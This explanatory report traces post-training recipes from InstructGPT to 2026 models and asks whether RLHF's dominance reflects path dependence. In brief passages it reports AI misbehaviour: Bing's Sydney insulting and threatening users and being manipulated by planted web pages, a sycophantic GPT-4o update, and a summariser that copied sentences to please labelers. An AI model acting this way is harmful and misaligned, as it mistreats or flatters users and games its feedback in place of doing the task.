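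NVIDIA uses all the main methods together. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it started with SFT, which included about 135,000 safety examples. For ordinary conversation, NVIDIA sampled several answers from GLM-5, a Chinese company's assistant, and used a reward model to choose the best one for SFT. It then applied reinforcement learning to a wide mixture of tasks, including chat, safety, maths and programming, and after that distilled from more than ten specialist models. NVIDIA added the specialists because, with so many tasks in the mixture, each batch had too few examples of any one task for the model to learn it well.

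*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later NVIDIA model for which an "alignment teacher" accounted for 30 percent of the distillation mixture, more than any other teacher. So these recipes still include separate training for assistant behaviour, although the reports mostly cover reasoning and agent tasks.

The table shows where each recipe used reinforcement learning. "Fresh samples" are answers from the model in training or a recent version of it.

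| Model | Reward model or other judge | Fresh samples | Policy-gradient training | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Two reward models | Each round, then throughout PPO | Later versions only | Helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | Reward model | Each of six rounds | None | – |
| Tülu 3 | Automatic checks | During reinforcement learning | After SFT and DPO | Checkable tasks |
| Olmo 3 | Mainly automatic checks | During reinforcement learning | After SFT and DPO | Mainly checkable tasks |
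| DeepSeek-R1 | Automatic checks, then reward models as well | During reinforcement learning | Two long stages | Mainly reasoning, with helpfulness and safety at the end |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Automatic checks and an AI judge | During reinforcement learning and distillation | Specialists and student | Reasoning, agent tasks, helpfulness and safety |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Automatic checks and the model itself | During reinforcement learning and distillation | Specialists | Specialist skills, including some that programs can't check |
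| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Different rewards for each task | During reinforcement learning and distillation | Before distillation, and in training specialists | Reasoning, agent tasks, chat and safety |

Not every developer merges specialists by on-policy distillation. According to Lambert and Timbers, Microsoft merged three specialists by SFT on their outputs and then ran more reinforcement learning. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with three successive stages of reinforcement learning, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with SFT and then reinforcement learning on several kinds of task together. Of the eight recipes in the table, only Llama 3's uses no policy gradient, and it predates the boom in reasoning models. Once a developer has built a system for reinforcement learning on maths and programming, adding a reward for helpfulness takes relatively little extra work. The use of reinforcement learning for assistant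 behaviour in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it works better for that purpose than online DPO would.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed

The companies with the strongest assistants have published much less about how they train them. Lambert and Timbers say only that the closed recipes of 2024 used "many stages of RLHF". OpenAI was still using reinforcement learning to shape ChatGPT's behaviour in 2025, with several reward signals at once, according to its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anthropic trains its models on documents and supervised conversations and also uses reinforcement learning. Google applies reinforcement learning to its production Gemini models after SFT.

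None of the three companies has published a full recipe for a recent model. Outsiders don't know which algorithms the companies use, how they divide training between behaviour and reasoning, how much of the reward comes from people, or which models wrote the supervised examples. Outsiders also don't know whether any of the companies has tested a version of its assistant trained with online DPO instead of reinforcement learning. If one did and kept reinforcement learning because it worked better, that would be stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than anything in the open recipes.

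In the closest published test, Google DeepMind compared Gemini models with and without reinforcement learning. It found little difference in safety but didn't measure which version people considered more helpful. Helpfulness was the main thing InstructGPT's labelers judged in 2022.

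## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic choose reinforcement learning?

By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were both training assistants with reinforcement learning, although OpenAI was also selling text-davinci-002, which it had trained with SFT. They may have preferred reinforcement learning because it worked best, or because they already knew how to do it. The second reason would be an example of path dependence, in which an early choice persists because of what people have since built around it. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists had little reason to abandon once they had learned it, though economists still disagree about whether any rival layout was better.

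RLHF is a case of path dependence only if the laboratories could easily have chosen another method at the start, what they built afterwards made it hard to switch, and another method would have worked about as well. If no other method would have worked about as well, reinforcement learning prevailed because it worked better, even if the laboratories first came to it by chance.

### What OpenAI had at hand

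Much of OpenAI's early work was on reinforcement learning. One project, Universe, collected video games and web-browsing tasks, and John Schulman now considers it a good idea that came a decade too early (TeamDay, *John Schulman*). Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train a team of agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2. Few people applied such methods to text. Huyen (2023) recalls that five years earlier, reinforcement learning and language research had used different tools and developed almost independently.

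According to Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, RLHF began with OpenAI's safety team. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model to do what people rate highly. He considered starting with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The resulting paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, covered Atari games and simulated robots.

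Christiano had meant to move on to language models by early 2018. In mid-2017 he had built a prototype with Alec Radford, using an older type of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* reports that the team needed 60,000 human labels to train a 774-million-parameter model to summarise, but only 5,000 for simpler tasks such as continuing a text in a given style. When summarising, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the original because the labelers preferred summaries that did this.

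The team had to build a lot of software for this project because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. For the Reddit summaries that followed, OpenAI managed its labelers more closely. Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* mentions a shared communication channel and regular checks on how often labelers agreed with researchers. Christiano thought the result was ready for use in products. A group that Ryan Lowe came to lead applied it to customers' requests, which produced InstructGPT.

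Schulman turned to language models only after GPT-3. In a 2023 interview for UC Berkeley, he told Kara Manke that he had decided to "jump on the bandwagon" when the safety team's work on summaries showed promise. So OpenAI's best-known reinforcement learning specialist joined people who already wanted models to learn from human judgments. The choice of PPO, OpenAI's own algorithm, looks more like convenience. Wolfe writes that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm would work, and that early projects adopted PPO because it was simple, robust and efficient.

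### The people who founded Anthropic

Anthropic's choice was connected to OpenAI's. Fortune (2023) reports that Amodei founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. On his website, Amodei says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and describes himself as a co-inventor of RLHF.

In a published conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei goes further and calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Another founder adds that the scaling work also helped the safety team forecast where AI was heading. The founders may remember their motives as simpler than they were, and OpenAI as a company had other reasons to build larger models. But if Amodei's account is even partly right, the people who later founded Anthropic had planned to use RLHF before GPT-3 existed, rather than turning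 to it only when they needed to make GPT-3 useful.

Anthropic was willing to change parts of the recipe. One of its first big research ideas was Constitutional AI, in which developers write a set of principles and a language model judges responses against them. The founders recall that the idea sounded crazy, and that it worked better once they had simplified it to little more than a multiple-choice question and a prompt. Constitutional AI replaced many of the human judgments but kept reinforcement learning as the last stage of training. The founders may have regarded human labels as an expense and reinforcement learning as settled, or reinforcement learning may simply have worked well for them.

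### The reasons they gave

One reason the researchers chose RLHF was that people can judge things they can't demonstrate. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of its attempts. People can recognise a backflip even though few could specify the joint movements the robot needs to do one. People can write summaries and answer questions themselves, so for text the argument for RLHF is only about cost and quality.

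They also argued that a model trained on human judgments could outperform the people who wrote its examples. But both arguments also apply to methods that don't use a policy gradient, and OpenAI's web-search system outperformed its human demonstrators without one.

Christiano's main reason was that he expected AI would eventually do work that people couldn't evaluate without help, and he was interested in ways to provide it. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the next, more capable system. Both methods build on RLHF because they need a model to learn from judgments that are expensive to collect. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that even basic RLHF was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that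 it worked and then find out where it failed.

When Irving arrived at OpenAI, he already intended to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. After its work on summarizing Reddit posts, Christiano's team began studying tasks in which people need AI help with parts of the work. A team with these plans had good reason to build a general system for training against a learned reward, even if SFT on the best samples would have made an equally good assistant in the meantime. Christiano also wrote that he preferred to push people towards something "cleaner and more flexible" than ad hoc fixes that gave developers no way to adjust the reward.

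OpenAI and Anthropic chose to learn from human judgments for substantive reasons. Those reasons give much less support for choosing PPO over other ways of using the same judgments, and nobody in the early projects seems to have spent much time on the alternatives.

### Could they have chosen differently?

OpenAI had its own supervised alternatives. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model* mentions that before InstructGPT, the company had tried to make GPT-3 less toxic by fine-tuning it on PALMS, a small dataset it had curated. In January 2021, it had also deployed a model trained only on demonstrations. If the team working on those models had been the larger one, OpenAI might have had its labelers produce better examples.

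Google took a different route with LaMDA, the dialogue model it announced in 2021. Crowdworkers rated LaMDA's responses for qualities such as good sense, interest and safety, and Google fine-tuned the model both to write responses and to predict those ratings. In use, LaMDA wrote several candidate responses, discarded any that it predicted people would find unsafe, and gave the user the highest-ranked of the rest. This is a form of best-of-*n*. Like OpenAI, Google trained on human judgments, but it used them to choose among responses instead of changing the model with a policy gradient.

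DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, for Sparrow, but this is weak evidence that a laboratory with no connection to OpenAI would have made the same choice. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano and Amodei, and Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow.

Better evidence comes from research on summaries. Wolfe traces OpenAI's method partly to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, a 2019 paper by university researchers. Earlier systems had used reinforcement learning to raise an automatic score for word overlap, but people often disliked the results. The paper replaced this score with a reward model trained on human ratings. So people outside OpenAI were already combining reinforcement learning with human feedback, though on a small scale.

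Any leading laboratory would probably have ended up training assistants on human judgments. Its choice of PPO, ranking or filtered SFT depended much more on who worked there. RLHF in the narrow sense therefore passes the first test of path dependence, but RLHF in the broad sense probably does not.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

The third condition, that a rival method would have done as well, is the hardest to check. Christiano argued about it at length with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared there in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He was answering the charge that his research had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He had a stake in whether the condition held, because the charge is weaker if developers could have done nearly as well without RLHF.

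In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka objected that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "via supervised learning on good dialogs". He had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and its PPO-trained successor. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of developers and made it easy for them to try. It then went viral because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

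Habryka answered that RLHF can train a model for a much wider range of goals. He thought good supervised dialogues would have been far more painful to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details, such as keeping the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano disagreed on both points. He thought OpenAI had probably written such dialogues anyway, and that examples specify behaviour more finely than rewards do. He also thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their much weaker underlying models. But he conceded that SFT works less well, which is a bigger difference than "very similar" suggests.

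Christiano was right about the dialogues. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said that trainers had written conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI combined these with InstructGPT's data, ran SFT on the mixture, and then collected rankings and used PPO for several rounds. It must therefore have had a supervised version of ChatGPT, but it published no comparison of that version with the finished one. It also did not say how many dialogues the trainers wrote, so Habryka could still be right that a purely supervised ChatGPT would have needed many more.

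Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, later gave an answer between the two. In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought someone could have come "decently close" if the GPT-3.5 base model had been available, but not with a single round of training on human-written text. He said a model has trouble fitting such text exactly because it may not be something the model could have written itself. Without reinforcement learning, he thought, a developer would have needed several rounds of SFT in which people edited the model's own answers. That could have come "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial".

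Schulman co-invented PPO, so he had no obvious reason to play down its importance. His answer also fits the later experiments, in which training on a model's own answers mattered more than the policy gradient. But he was describing a method that nobody had tried at that scale, and "pretty close" could still mean a difference that users would have noticed.

### Sydney

In February 2023, Habryka thought Microsoft's new chatbot for its Bing search engine offered a test of how much RLHF had mattered. The chatbot called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened users, and another forum member had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and RLHF had mattered a great deal.

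One commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, although neither had been through RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages there to manipulate it, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix the problem.

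Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, in 2022, used the whole set of methods behind its instruction-following models, which he called the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. He said these versions were often impressive but sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Bad behaviour of this kind therefore doesn't show that a developer left out RLHF.

A more cautious suggestion in the same discussion was that SFT and RLHF differ modestly in how well they produce good answers, but more in how well they prevent bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. Average scores, like the ones Christiano used to compare OpenAI's two models, might not show this difference, especially if nobody was trying to provoke the models. DeepMind's adversarial tests of Sparrow also support this suggestion. But a commercial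 developer could also have filtered its supervised model's answers for safety, as Google did with LaMDA.

### What the other chatbots had in common

Even if RLHF made ChatGPT better, it may not have been why ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after text-davinci-003. It had trained both with PPO, and one commenter on Christiano's essay found them about equally good. But text-davinci-003 was available to developers who paid to use it through OpenAI's programming interface, while anyone could talk to ChatGPT for free. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

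The comparison isn't perfect, because text-davinci-003 had only two days to attract attention on its own. Other systems from the period help to fill in the picture:

| System | Policy-gradient training on human judgments | Trained for conversation | Free and open to the public in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | no | no | no |
| text-davinci-003 | yes | no | no |
| LaMDA | no | yes | limited trial |
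| Sparrow | yes | yes | no |
| Anthropic's assistant of April 2022 | yes | yes | no |
| ChatGPT | yes | yes | yes |

RLHF wasn't enough to produce a mass-market assistant, since three other systems were trained with it and didn't become one. The table can't show whether RLHF was necessary, because no system open to the public was trained as a general assistant using only supervised learning. The closest was Character.AI, a free chatbot that two of LaMDA's developers opened to the public in September 2022. It attracted many users, but mostly for role-play, and outsiders didn't know whether its models were trained with RLHF.

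Schulman saw a similar limitation in LaMDA. He told Patel that its published examples were mostly for fun, with the model pretending to be a character, and that it couldn't help him rewrite code. That limitation reflects the tasks Google gave the model and its base model's programming ability more than how Google used its ratings. Google also chose not to offer LaMDA widely, and DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, so neither laboratory could have had the first successful chatbot with these models, whatever algorithm it used.

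The base model was necessary too, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT caught on when it did. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and developers could already use similar models for most of that year. OpenAI's staff didn't expect much from ChatGPT. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested it and "no one really raved about it", while colleagues were more excited about GPT-4, which had already finished training. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, though it also made things up slightly less often.

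The conversational format may have improved the model as well as the product. InstructGPT's labelers had to decide what counted as a helpful completion, which Schulman thought confused both them and the model. With conversations, labelers had an intuitive idea of what a helpful robot should be like, so they produced more consistent data and the model had a more coherent personality. A developer could have gained this advantage as easily with SFT as with PPO.

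### Did success lock the method in?

ChatGPT made RLHF famous. In its launch post, OpenAI said that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. By June 2023, an MIT report, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2023), described the method as "catapulted into public view" by ChatGPT, Sparrow and Claude. Companies that wanted to compete with ChatGPT had a published recipe to follow but no way of knowing which parts they could leave out. Copying all of it was the safe choice, and Meta did so for Llama 2.

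Open-source software then made PPO easier to use. Hugging Face's popular TRL library began as a PPO implementation for language models. In April 2023, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which ran all three stages of InstructGPT's recipe. Before that, a small group had to write much of this code itself. Existing software, trained staff and a famous success can keep a method in use after a better or simpler one appears.

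But they didn't keep developers from leaving PPO. TRL added DPO within months of its publication in 2023, and by early 2025 the developers of Zephyr, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 had all chosen alternatives to PPO. Many developers changed algorithms in a year or two, unlike typists, who stayed with QWERTY for generations.

Switching from PPO was easy because most of the investment wasn't specific to it. The same human comparisons, labelers, labeling instructions and tests of the finished model work just as well for DPO. A laboratory that moves to online DPO can also keep its reward model and its software for sampling answers. If developers were locked into anything, it was training on comparisons.

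OpenAI and Anthropic, which pioneered the use of reinforcement learning to train assistants, may still be somewhat locked in to it. They have the most experience with it, so they have the least to gain from a substitute that works only about as well, especially since they need a reinforcement learning system for reasoning anyway.

The early choice may also have affected which alternatives researchers thought to try. They combined ranking losses with human comparisons only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the problem famous. Christiano argued in the comments that a world without RLHF would most likely be one in which "hackier alternatives work just as well", not one in which too few people had tried RLHF. Before ChatGPT, though, few people were trying the alternatives. The labs with the most human comparisons already had a method that worked, and most other researchers had neither the comparisons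 nor a base model good enough to make the experiment worth running.
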